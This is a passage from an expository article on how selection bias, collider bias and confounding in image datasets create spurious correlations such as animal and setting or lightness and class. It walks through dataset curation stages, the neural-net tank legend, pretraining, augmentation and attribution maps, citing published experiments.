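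A combination of values that never enters the dataset causes a different problem. If the sample has no outdoor cats, its odds of dog to cat in an outdoor picture are infinite, so a prediction based on the sample would label the animal behind the bush "dog" with certainty. The sample provides no basis for labeling a clear picture of a cat on grass, because it contains no such pictures. The definition of recoverability excludes this situation by requiring every combination of values to have a positive probability in the selected data. When dogs and cats never share a setting and every picture is clear, a rule based on setting fits the labels as well as one based on shape, as with the stars and moons.

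A classifier can therefore fail on outdoor cats because the pictures are ambiguous, because the sample contains no outdoor cats, or because the network relies on the setting, which is easier to learn. In the last case, the pictures are clear and the sample includes outdoor cats, so the best classifier for the sample would also work in deployment. More pictures from the same source would not correct the answer for an ambiguous picture, and they would not add outdoor cats if the selection process always excludes them.

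The right outside data would correct the ambiguous answers. Bareinboim and colleagues show in a corollary that P(y | x) is recoverable if the setting of each training picture is recorded, surveys tell us how common the four combinations are in the population, and all four occur in the sample. Selection changes how many outdoor cats are in the sample but not what an outdoor cat looks like, so we can use the population figures to replace the 9 in the calculation with a 1. Importance weighting, which counts rare kinds of picture more heavily, uses the same reasoning.

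### A common cause can produce the same sample

Confounding can create the same correlation without selection. Suppose half of all pet photographs come from farms and half from flats. On farms, 94.7% of the photographs show dogs and 94.7% are taken outdoors. In flats, 94.7% show cats and 94.7% are taken indoors. Within each group, the animal and the setting are independent. A random sample of 2,000 photographs would have on average about 900 dogs outdoors, 100 dogs indoors, 100 cats outdoors and 900 cats indoors, just like the walks-and-sofas sample. If the animals and settings also look alike in the two samples, it is impossible to tell from the pictures and labels alone whether selection or confounding produced the correlation.

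But the correct prediction differs because, in the population of farms and flats, nine out of ten outdoor pictures really show dogs. The right answer for the animal behind the bush is therefore 69%, and lowering it to 20% as a correction would make the classifier worse for that population.

Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) prove in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* that the two-headed arrow often used in causal graphs for a hidden common cause can also represent hidden selection. Their example is a mechanic who sees only cars that would not start, each with a flat battery, a broken starter or both. If each fault independently affects 10% of all cars, giving every car a charged battery would let 90% of cars in general start, but only 47% of those in her garage. She can predict this correctly by treating the two faults as correlated, even if she never thinks about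 how the cars were selected. The same model would give wrong predictions for cars in general.

Confounding can be corrected by measuring the common cause or breaking its influence. If each picture came with a record of the household, the setting would add nothing to the prediction. An animal on a farm that looked four times more like a cat than a dog would have an 82% chance of being a dog, indoors or out. The same record would not help with the walks-and-sofas sample, because owners of every kind leave out indoor dogs and outdoor cats. A photographer could break the household's influence by tossing a coin to decide where each animal poses, but if an editor then threw away most of the outdoor cats, setting and species would be correlated again.

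*Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) makes the same point about randomised trials. In its simulated drug trial, half of all patients are severely ill, but the researchers recruit 70% of the severe cases and 30% of the mild ones, so severe cases make up 70% of the participants. The trial would give the wrong average effect for patients as a whole if the drug works differently in severe cases. This is selection bias but not collider bias. Griffith and colleagues note that an effect estimated from a sample like this is still valid for the people in it, whereas collider bias distorts causal estimates even within the sample.

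Some training methods also require deciding which mechanism is at work. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (2024) calls the two mechanisms "fork-specific" and "collider-specific", and warns that adjusting for the wrong variables introduces bias. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, study two penalties that discourage a classifier from using an irrelevant attribute. One pushes the classifier's outputs to have the same distribution at every value of the attribute, and the other does this separately within each label.

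Applying the first penalty to the walks-and-sofas sample would be a mistake. A perfect classifier predicts "dog" for 90% of outdoor pictures and 10% of indoor ones, because those are the shares that show dogs, so the first penalty would penalize its correct predictions. Within each label, its outputs are the same in both settings, so the second penalty would be zero. Veitch and colleagues show that the second penalty is appropriate whenever the label causes the input, whether the correlation comes from selection or a common cause. The photographs fit this case because the label names the animal that produced the image.

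The mechanism matters more when the input causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful. Suppose people who review books are more positive than people who review clothes, and book buyers also give more helpful votes. Positive reviews will then tend to have more helpful votes because product type is a common cause of tone and votes, and the first penalty is the right one. If the correlation arose instead because a website chose which reviews to keep based on both tone and votes, the second penalty would be right, provided that tone doesn't affect helpfulness.

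Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single constraint of this kind is valid for every mechanism. They also find that the mechanism can be identified from the data only under special conditions, such as having several training environments with the same mix of causal features, and that otherwise a person has to specify it.

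Their experiment with photographs of toys gives an idea of how much the wrong constraint reduces accuracy. Lighting matched the toy's category in at least 90% of training pictures and was unrelated to it in the test. The correct constraint, which compared outputs within each label and environment, gave 85.4% accuracy. Ignoring the environment reduced this to 79.7%, ignoring the label to 76.2%, and ignoring both to 72.7%. Ordinary training gave 65.5%, so even the wrong constraints helped when the researchers tuned their strength, but a wrong constraint that was too strong pushed accuracy below 40%. In this experiment, the correlation arose because the category determined the lighting. The researchers tested correlations due to selection only on small synthetic datasets.

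### When deployment repeats the selection

Griffith and colleagues point out that collider bias can improve predictions if the same selection operates in deployment. Suppose researchers in London develop a model to predict which COVID-19 tests will be positive. It should also work well in North East England if the same factors lead people to take a test there, because the associations that selection created in the London data will also exist among people tested in the north-east. The model will do worse at predicting who in the general population is infected, because most of those people have not taken a test.

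Selection can bias a causal estimate even when it doesn't prevent useful predictions. Rohde and Hazlett (2023), in *Revisiting sample selection as a threat to internal validity*, consider police records that cover only stops. An officer's decision to stop someone may depend on the person's perceived race and on unrecorded circumstances that also affect the use of force. If so, comparing how often officers used force against people of different races gives a biased estimate of the effect of race, even for the people they stopped. The same comparison could still help predict the use of force in future stops if officers kept choosing whom to stop in the same way.

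For the photographs, the choice depends on how often dogs appear outdoors and cats indoors in deployment. A phone app that sorts owners' pictures may receive the same mixture as the training set. The rule based on setting would then be right for 90% of the app's pictures. If appearance is right 80% of the time, removing the correlation would lower accuracy by 10 percentage points. The setting rule is more accurate as long as more than 80% of pictures show a dog outdoors or a cat indoors. The share could easily be below 80% for a home security camera that records both animals wherever they go.

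## How images are chosen for a dataset

An image can drop out of a dataset at five stages: when someone decides whether to take the picture, when a search query runs, when labellers vote on the results, when a program filters them, and when a developer cuts the collection down for training. Each stage multiplies the odds ratio between an image's class and its setting by its own factor.

### The photographer

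At the first stage, both the object and its surroundings affect whether an image is included. If owners photograph dogs on walks and cats on sofas, the animal and the setting will be strongly correlated in the images. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) called the habits of photographers "capture bias". One of their examples was an image search for mugs, in which almost every mug had its handle on the right. A habit like this misleads a classifier only if photographers treat other objects differently. If they also photographed every jug with its handle on the right, the direction of the handle would not help distinguish mugs from jugs.

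Boats are a harder case, because nearly every boat is in water, whoever takes the picture. The correlation is real, but its strength in a dataset also depends on the pictures without boats. If these include few empty lakes and rivers, water predicts a boat better in the dataset than in life. In a related test, Torralba and Efros trained a car detector on each of six datasets, then tested it against non-cars pooled from all six instead of only those from its own dataset. Average precision, a score for ranking true cars above everything else, fell by 16 to 20% on three of the datasets. Of the other three, it rose on ImageNet and fell by no more than 6% on the rest.

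Datasets of objects photographed in a laboratory can be biased too. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes classifiers that were given only a small, apparently blank patch of background from each image. They beat chance on every dataset, and by more on those photographed under controlled conditions than on those collected from the web. A likely reason is that each object was photographed in its own session, so the lighting differed between objects.

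### The search query

ImageNet's builders found candidate images by searching for each class on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and on search engines. OpenAI used text queries on a larger scale for CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. It collected about 400 million image-text pairs by looking for text that matched one of roughly 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). According to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), the queries were common words, word pairs and names from Wikipedia and WordNet, a lexical database.

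At this stage, a picture's inclusion depends on what it shows and what its caption says. The setting matters only if it changes the caption. Suppose owners write "dog" beside 60% of their outdoor dog pictures but only 30% of their indoor ones, where the caption is more often about something else, such as a party. If they write "cat" beside half of their cat pictures in both settings, searching for the two words multiplies the odds ratio between dogs and outdoor settings by (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5) = 2. Limiting the number of image-caption pairs per query adds no further bias if the builders choose at random among the matches. Two-word queries could add more bias, since "guard dog" probably returns many pictures taken in yards and "house cat" many taken in living rooms.

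*What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) compares ImageNet with LAIONet, a dataset that its researchers selected from the large web collection LAION by text alone. In their causal graph for LAIONet, the image has no influence on selection once the text is known. The graph for ImageNet has an extra arrow from the image to selection, because labellers looked at the pictures. Images within an ImageNet class resemble one another more than those in a LAIONet class, and classifiers trained on ImageNet do worse on LAIONet. The paper attributes the greater similarity to the extra arrow. (LAION's own builders had already used CLIP to discard pairs whose image and text did not match, so images did affect selection there, but at an earlier stage.)

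Torralba and Efros suggested starting with a large collection of unlabelled images and paying people to label them. This would remove the effect of the search query, but the images would still reflect the photographers' habits.

### Guessing which dataset an image came from

Torralba and Efros also trained a simple linear classifier to name which of 12 datasets an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. It was right for 39% of new images, compared with 8% by chance. When they used only cropped pictures of cars, from five datasets, the figure was 61%, compared with 20% by chance. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars. Such differences made classifiers that looked for cars perform worse on other datasets. Their average precision was 53.4% on test images from their own dataset and 27.5% on images from the others.

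Datasets have since become far larger and more varied, but neural networks can still easily tell them apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network on a million images from each of three collections: YFCC, taken from Flickr; CC, made up of captioned images from across the internet; and DataComp, taken from the web archive Common Crawl. The network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with the third it would get right by guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He split YFCC at random into three fake datasets. The network could memorise which dataset each training image belonged to if there were few enough images, but it did no better than chance on new ones.

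Researchers disagree about what the network recognises. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed most of the information from the images and trained new classifiers on what remained. The reference accuracy, with whole images and a shorter training run, was 82.0%. Accuracy was 73.2% with only the outlines of objects, 63.8% with one-sentence captions written by another model, and 48.5% with a single average colour per image. YFCC's images were darker than the others and had more outdoor scenes with people, while DataComp had many digital graphics. Zeng and colleagues concluded that the datasets differ in their content.

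Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of the networks' accuracy in identifying which collection an image came from is due to image resolution. The collections' images differ in original size, and shrinking them all to 224 by 224 pixels leaves traces of that size. When they gave three trained networks meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75 to 83% of them to DataComp. Shrinking real images further and then enlarging them reduced accuracy from about 85% to about 70%. Accuracy rose to between 88 and 89% when networks saw only the difference between an image and a resized copy.

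Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the images by content without using the dataset labels, and the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time. They conclude that the differences in content are small, but a simple classifier trained on the same measurements of content was right 67% of the time. The low figure for grouping shows only that the source is not the main way in which the images differ. The resizing experiments are convincing evidence that networks use resolution, but they don't explain how a classifier that read only captions could be right almost twice as often as chance. The difference images also keep fine detail such as edges, so they don't isolate the traces of resizing.

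The experiments are only indirect evidence about collider bias. A dataset with too many outdoor pictures of every animal would be easy to recognise even if animal and setting were unrelated in it, and two datasets with the same bias would be hard to tell apart. Liu and He tested all 20 combinations of three datasets out of six. Accuracy in telling the datasets apart was below 80% only in the four combinations that included both DataComp and LAION, which both come from Common Crawl.

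### The labellers' vote

Search results contain many mistakes, so dataset builders pay people to check them. For ImageNet, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, looked at a grid of candidate images and picked those that showed a given class. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency. Both the object's class and how easily people recognise it affect whether an image is included.

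In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's selection process to build a new test set, ImageNet-V2. They searched Flickr for images from the same period, copied the original task and instructions, and showed each image to at least ten workers. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

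The researchers made three versions of the test set from the same candidate images, removing any incorrect ones they found. Each version had ten images per class.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies in the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
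| Highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The rule for using the votes therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points. The result in the first row was puzzling because the original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, slightly lower than that of the new images. Recht and colleagues thought that small variations in how people labelled the images had made the new ones harder.

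Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a statistical explanation for most of the drop. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency. Suppose someone flips each of many fair coins ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but they will land heads only about half the time on later flips. Most of the Flickr candidates had lower true frequencies than ImageNet's images, which had already passed a vote, so a candidate with a high estimate was more likely than an ImageNet image with the same estimate to have been overestimated by chance.

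The estimate is a collider because it depends on both an image's true frequency and the luck of which workers saw it. Among images with the same estimate, the luckier ones therefore have lower true frequencies. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, the new test set is a mixture of the intended distribution, with weight n/(n + α + β), and the unfiltered candidates, where n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe the spread of frequencies among the candidates. If α and β are both 2, the intended distribution has a weight of 71% with ten workers and 91% with forty.

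When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Adjusting for these measurements reduced the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7, and correcting for the remaining noise reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The last correction depends on a fitted model of the true frequencies, though a different method gave a similar figure of 4.6. The rest of the gap may have several causes, including changes over the years in what workers accept as an example of a class. Both teams agree that classifiers are sensitive to selection frequency, but they disagree on whether the new test set matched the old one, and the remeasurement is strong evidence that it did not.

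### Clarity and typical settings

Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out what a vote does to a dataset under a strict rule. S labellers look at each image independently, and the image enters only if they all give the same label. If a single labeller gives label y to image x with probability P(y | x), then

P(all S labellers choose y | x) = P(y | x)^S,

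and the image's chance of entering is the sum of this over all the labels. With five labellers, an image that 99% of people would call a dog enters 95% of the time. One that 80% would call a dog enters 33% of the time, and one that divides people equally enters 6% of the time. The dataset therefore has few images near the boundary between classes. Its labels also look more certain than they should. Of the images in the 80% group that get in, 99.9% have the label "dog".

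Real datasets have used looser rules with a similar aim. ImageNet included an image only if a convincing majority of labellers voted that it matched the category. The students who labelled CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, were told that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out.

Aitchison wanted to explain why Bayesian neural networks, which average over many possible parameter values, often predict better when each training example counts as stronger evidence than standard theory allows. Raising the probability to the power S strengthens the evidence in the same way. He tested the idea on galaxy pictures with about 50 labels each. Strengthening the evidence changed the test error by a factor of about three for the pictures with the most agreement, compared with about 20% for a random selection. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation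 and the Prior* (2021) found that the best strength did not equal the number of labellers, so voting cannot be the whole explanation. This objection applies to the theory of Bayesian networks and does not affect the arithmetic of unanimous votes.

If labellers judge only the animal, voting selects for clear images without creating an association between the animal and its setting. Blurred dogs drop out at the same rate on grass and on sofas, so the odds ratio between animal and setting stays the same. A classifier trained on the result may do badly on hard images because the dataset contains few of them, but the vote adds no new correlation between animal and background for it to learn.

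Labellers see the whole picture and may use the setting to identify an unclear animal. Suppose the visible part of a dog favours "dog" by 4 to 1, and labellers treat an outdoor setting as favouring a dog by 3 to 1 and an indoor one as favouring a cat by 3 to 1. Each labeller then says "dog" with probability 12/13 if the animal is outdoors and 4/7 if it is indoors. Five labellers all say "dog" for 67% of such dogs outdoors but only 6% of those indoors. Suppose equally unclear cats follow the opposite pattern, and the dataset keeps only pictures on which all five labellers agree. Among correctly labelled pictures of this kind, that rule multiplies the odds ratio between dogs and outdoor settings by about 121. For animals whose appearance favours the right answer by 999 to 1, the factor is only 1.03.

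The example assumes that labellers rely this much on the setting, which the ImageNet experiments did not measure. But it shows how the same vote can be harmless for clear pictures and harmful for unclear ones. Adding hard pictures at random would correct a shortage of hard cases, but correcting the association between animal and setting requires more pictures of dogs indoors and cats outdoors.

### Filters for images from the web

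Nobody can check billions of images by hand, so builders of web-scale datasets use automatic filters, usually the CLIP score. CLIP converts an image and its caption into two vectors (lists of numbers), and the score measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) notes that LAION's builders relied mainly on this score, and that the best of DataComp's initial filters combined it with similarity to ImageNet's training images. Other methods mask any writing in a picture before scoring it, or use a version of CLIP trained further on high-quality data. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) proposes a finer test that substitutes individual phrases in the caption to decide whether to keep the pair.

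Filtering can greatly improve accuracy. In *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025), a CLIP model trained on a whole DataComp pool scored only 2.5% on ImageNet, while models trained on a quarter of the pool, selected by how informative the text was, scored 5 to 8 percentage points higher. Average performance across 38 tasks was almost the same, however. ImageNet's images were themselves selected by vote, so a gain there may partly reflect a training set that has become more like the test set.

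Whether an image is included depends on its subject and on how well the caption fits, as scored by the filter's model. Typical examples are more likely to be included. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) tested CLIP-score filtering on computer-generated images for the CIFAR-10 classes. The selected images were consistently closer to the more uniform part of the real data than to the more varied part, with all three networks used to measure the distance. The paper warns that this can lower accuracy on both familiar and new kinds of image.

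A filter that favors typical images could link class to setting in the dataset. If the filter's model has learned to associate dogs with grass, a picture captioned "my dog" might score higher when the dog is outdoors than when it is on a sofa. A caption such as "my dog asleep on the sofa" would reduce the difference because it describes the sofa too. None of these studies measured the odds ratio between class and setting before and after filtering, so the size of the effect is unknown.

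Repeated filtering could make selection bias worse. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) studies a procedure in which a model helps choose its own training data. According to the paper, such a model tends to select examples that confirm what it has already learned, which could disadvantage minority views. The paper's remedy is to mix in other data, and it also suggests filtering some groups of images less strictly. Filtering by similarity to ImageNet can also pass on associations that ImageNet's photographers and labellers created.

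### The final subset

Developers sometimes train on a small part of a dataset, called a coreset, to save computing time. A common method gives each example a difficulty score and selects by score. An example's class and its difficulty for a model both affect whether it is included. For a model that uses the background, a dog on a sofa is usually harder than a dog on grass, so keeping the easy examples strengthens the association between dogs and grass, and keeping the hard ones weakens it.

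Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested ways of selecting a subset of training data on ten image and text datasets with known misleading correlations. They used five scores to measure how difficult each example was. Three came from training a first model: how far its predictions were from the correct label (EL2N), how uncertain they were, and how often the model learned an example and then forgot it. The other two measured each example's distance from the centre of its cluster or class, using features from a pretrained network. The five selection policies kept the hardest examples, the easiest, those of middling difficulty, a spread of difficulties, or a random sample.

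The bias level of a dataset is the largest value of P(a | y) / P(a), where y is a class and a is a feature such as the setting. In the walks-and-sofas sample, 90% of dogs but only 50% of all animals are outdoors, so the bias level is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. In a dataset of cars that appear with misleading objects, a random tenth of the data had a bias level of 1.92. Selecting the hardest tenth by EL2N reduced this to 1.54, and selecting the easiest tenth raised it to 2.0. Selecting by distance from the nearest cluster centre gave levels of 1.92 to 1.93, about the same as random selection.

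A lower bias level did not reliably produce a better classifier. Dharmasiri and colleagues judged each classifier by its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of class and feature where it did worst. The table shows worst-group accuracy for five of the ten datasets, with 40% of the data kept and EL2N as the difficulty score. The balanced subsets took equal numbers of examples from each combination, as far as the data allowed. Building them requires knowing the misleading feature in advance.

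| Dataset | Random | Balanced | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 73.8% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 77.4% | 72.0% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 60.5% | 57.6% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Celeb-A (hair colour in portraits) | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

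The hardest examples gave better worst-group accuracy than a random sample on six of the ten datasets, the same on one and worse on three. On CivilComments, the hardest examples had a lower bias level than the random sample, but their worst-group accuracy was 14 points lower.

The problem was greatest in very small subsets. To separate difficulty from bias, Dharmasiri and colleagues built subsets with the same number of examples from each combination of class and feature, varying only how hard the examples were. On Waterbirds and the car dataset, choosing the hardest examples gave worse results than choosing at random, even though the bias level was the same. Very hard examples include mislabelled and odd ones, from which a model learns little about the class. Leaving out the hardest 3% improved results in several of the smallest subsets, even though it raised the bias level. When nobody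 has recorded the misleading feature, Dharmasiri and colleagues recommend keeping hard examples, but only in a subset large enough to perform at least as well as a random one of the same size.

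## Lighting and other recording conditions that match the label

Teachers of machine learning have long told a story about a neural network that the US Army trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs of a forest. The network classified every picture correctly in both the training set and a held-out set, but it did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it on new photographs. Someone noticed that the photographer had taken the pictures of tanks on cloudy days and the pictures of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

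The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, collects versions from the early 1990s onwards and finds no primary source for any of them. Authors who cite a source usually cite another retelling, such as one that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992. The details also conflict. In the Dreyfus version, the tanks are in sunshine and the empty forest is under cloud. In other versions, the network has to tell American tanks from Soviet ones, or real tanks from plywood ones. In one version, the two rolls of film were developed differently. One person remembered hearing, in 1984, a version about pigeons.

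Gwern traces the legend to a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, on a network that could detect tanks. He had said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Nobody seems to have confirmed this. The talk was probably about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall on aerial photographs, which the Army then classified. Their system first reduced each photograph to something like an outline drawing, which discards overall brightness, so it may not have been able to make this mistake.

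The tank story is an example of selection bias in some versions but not others. If the photographer could have found scenes with and without tanks in both kinds of weather, then the presence of tanks and the weather together determined which photographs were taken, and the correlation is collider bias. In a 2017 version, the Red Army trained mostly in good weather and satellites could see the ground only under clear skies. The tanks would then be out because the weather was good, and that correlation would persist in deployment. Clouds would hide tanks and empty fields alike, so they would not create a correlation between tanks and weather.

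### Animals in the dark, vehicles in the light

Gwern argued that the image networks of 2017 were much less likely to fail in this way. Developers usually normalise their pictures so that overall brightness varies less. They also add brighter, darker or cropped copies to the data, which makes brightness a poorer guide to the label. Convolutional networks tend to respond to edges and shapes. Most are pretrained on a large collection such as ImageNet, whose pictures come from so many people and cameras that few shortcuts work across all its classes. Standard diagnostics would probably reveal a network that was measuring only brightness, because it could not locate the tank in the picture.

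Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran an experiment that closely resembles the legend. They took 15,000 images of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, leaving out images that contained both. They first adjusted every image so that its lightness values followed the same symmetrical distribution. They then made one dataset by darkening half of the animals and lightening half of the vehicles, and a balanced dataset by darkening a quarter of each class and lightening another quarter.

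The table shows the AUROC of networks trained on each dataset, measured on test images from all three. AUROC here is the chance, in per cent, that a network ranks a random animal image as more animal-like than a random vehicle image, so guessing scores 50. Each figure averages the results from five random splits of the data, with five networks per split.

| Training data | Tested with lightness matching class | Tested with lightness balanced | Tested on baseline images |
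|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness matches class | 96.8 | 64.3 | 87.0 |
| Lightness balanced | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| Baseline | 87.5 | 87.7 | 89.8 |

On a held-out set from the same source, the first network would have looked like the best of the three. Its score of 87.0 on the baseline images shows that it had learned a good deal about animals and vehicles, but when lightness conflicted with what it had learned about them, its predictions followed lightness.

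The network's AUROC was 96.8 on the matching data and 64.3 on the balanced data, and a simple rule gives almost the same scores. Suppose a classifier ranks all darkened images as animals and all lightened ones as vehicles, and uses appearance only to compare images of the same lightness. In the matching data, it ranks three quarters of the animal–vehicle pairs by lightness, always correctly. If it ranks the other pairs correctly 87% of the time, its AUROC is 75 + 0.25 × 87 = 96.8. In the balanced data, it ranks 62.5% of the pairs by lightness and gets half of them wrong, so its AUROC is 31.25 + 0.375 × 87 = 63.9.

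Relying this heavily on lightness was the right policy for the training sample, which contained no darkened vehicles and no lightened animals. The experiment therefore shows that a convolutional network will use overall lightness when that helps, regardless of any tendency to rely on edges, but not that this network favored lightness over an equally reliable shape.

Most of Gwern's other safeguards were absent. Clark and colleagues used a small network with three rounds of convolution and random starting parameters, and they describe no pretraining or brightness augmentation. Lightness was also one of the network's three input channels, alongside hue and saturation, which made it unusually easy for the network to use. Giving all the images the same lightness distribution would have removed the signal, since the researchers made the baseline that way. Normalising only the average and spread,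 as is common, would have left some of the signal, because the darkened images had a longer tail of bright pixels and the lightened ones had a longer tail of dark pixels.

In this dataset the class determined the lightness, so neither selection nor a common cause produced the correlation. But a curator could have produced a similar training set by discarding dark vehicles and light animals.

### Pretraining and augmentation

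Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, tested the argument about pretraining by tinting ImageNet. They blended 75% of each original pixel with 25% of a colour. Each of the 1,000 classes had its own colour. In training, half of the images received their class's colour and the rest received a random one. In the test, all the images received random colours.

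They fine-tuned two pretrained networks, one of them CLIP, and compared them with networks trained from scratch on the tinted images. Because pretrained networks are usually more accurate on everything, the researchers measured how far each one's test accuracy exceeded the accuracy they would expect from a scratch-trained network that did equally well on the biased data. The advantage was close to zero and stayed there when they made the bias stronger or weaker. But pretraining helped substantially when the test images were tinted and the training images were not.

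The result also weakens the argument that diverse data is enough protection. ImageNet's photographs are very varied, but that variety did not protect the networks from a colour that matched the label within each class. Variety protects against a recording condition only if the condition varies independently of the class.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem about logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a combination of the training inputs, so training can adjust the weights only in directions in which those inputs vary. In those directions, training reaches the same answer from any starting point if the loss has a minimum. In all other directions, the weights keep their starting values, so pretraining can still have an effect there.

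The tank story is a small example of this. Suppose one feature is +1 for a tank and −1 for empty forest, and another is +1 for a cloudy sky and −1 for a sunny one. If every tank is under cloud and every empty forest is in sunshine, the two features are always equal, so training raises both weights by the same amount. The classifier's output for a tank in sunshine is the tank weight minus the cloud weight, and training never changes that difference. A pretrained classifier that began with more weight on tanks would therefore classify the picture correctly. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because the loss has no minimum when the classes are perfectly separated, but the argument about directions still applies. If a few of the tanks were in sunshine, the features would no longer always match, so training would determine both weights and the advantage from pretraining would disappear.

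So pretraining may help most in the extreme case the legend describes, and less when the bias is strong but imperfect. The theorem is only a guide to deep networks, because they are not linear, but the tint experiment agrees with it.

Pretrained networks also carry information about how a picture was recorded. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 of them in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They trained a simple classifier to identify the camera's manufacturer from each network's internal summary of a photograph. They hid the central 95% of the picture so that its subject wouldn't give the camera away. With summaries from CLIP and similar networks, accuracy was always above 20% and sometimes above 30%, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine manufacturers. With the best networks, accuracy was also above 80% at identifying which of six JPEG compression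 settings had been applied to an image, although people often cannot see the difference.

These traces can affect which images a network treats as similar. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used one picture of each pair to search for the other. Some networks almost always found the right match when the other pictures in the collection came from a different type of camera than the query, but the success rate could drop below 85% when those pictures came from the same type of camera as the query. If a dataset's cat pictures came mainly from phones and its dog pictures from older cameras, a classifier built on such a network could use the camera traces as a confounding signal, and nobody would notice them by looking at the pictures.

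Augmenting the training images reduces these traces. The networks that retained the least information about image processing had been trained with strong changes to colour and geometry, so Ramos and colleagues trained CLIP-style networks with and without random colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring. These changes greatly reduced the information about compression and sharpening, but reduced the information about cameras less, and inconsistently. Augmentation only helps with features the developer thinks to vary. Random brightening would probably have disrupted the lightness signal in the animals-and-vehicles experiment, but it would have little effect on a watermark.

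### Attribution maps as detectors

An attribution map scores each pixel by its importance to the network's output. Developers often use these maps to look for misleading signals. In a well-known example from 2019, a map for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, which appeared more often in one class than the other. Clark and colleagues point out that this does not establish why the map highlighted the watermark. Watermarks are bright and have sharp edges, so a map might highlight them even if the network had not learned to associate them with horses.

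One experiment used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In a balanced version, half of each class had the watermark, and in a third version no picture did. Networks trained on the first version had an AUROC of 92.3 on similar data, 79.0 on balanced data and 86.3 on pictures without watermarks. Networks trained on the balanced version scored between 88 and 90 on all three.

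Unlike the lightness dataset, this one contained many counterexamples, so the best classifier would give the watermark some weight but let clear pictures override it. In the sample, a watermark multiplies the odds of a dog rather than a cat by four, and its absence divides them by four. Suppose that appearance alone gives an AUROC of 86.3 and that its evidence follows bell curves of equal width for the two animals. A classifier that combined both sources of evidence correctly would then score about 93 on matching data and 79 on balanced data, very close to the networks' results. The networks therefore seem to have given the watermark about as much weight as the sample justified. They learned the animals slightly less well than networks trained without watermarks, which scored 89.8 on clean pictures.

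The researchers then put the watermark on all the test pictures and applied five attribution methods. They divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole picture, so a ratio of 2 means the watermark's pixels were twice as important as the picture's average pixel. The table gives the average ratios for pictures of cats.

| Attribution method | Trained with watermark matching class | Trained with watermark balanced | Trained without watermarks |
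|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
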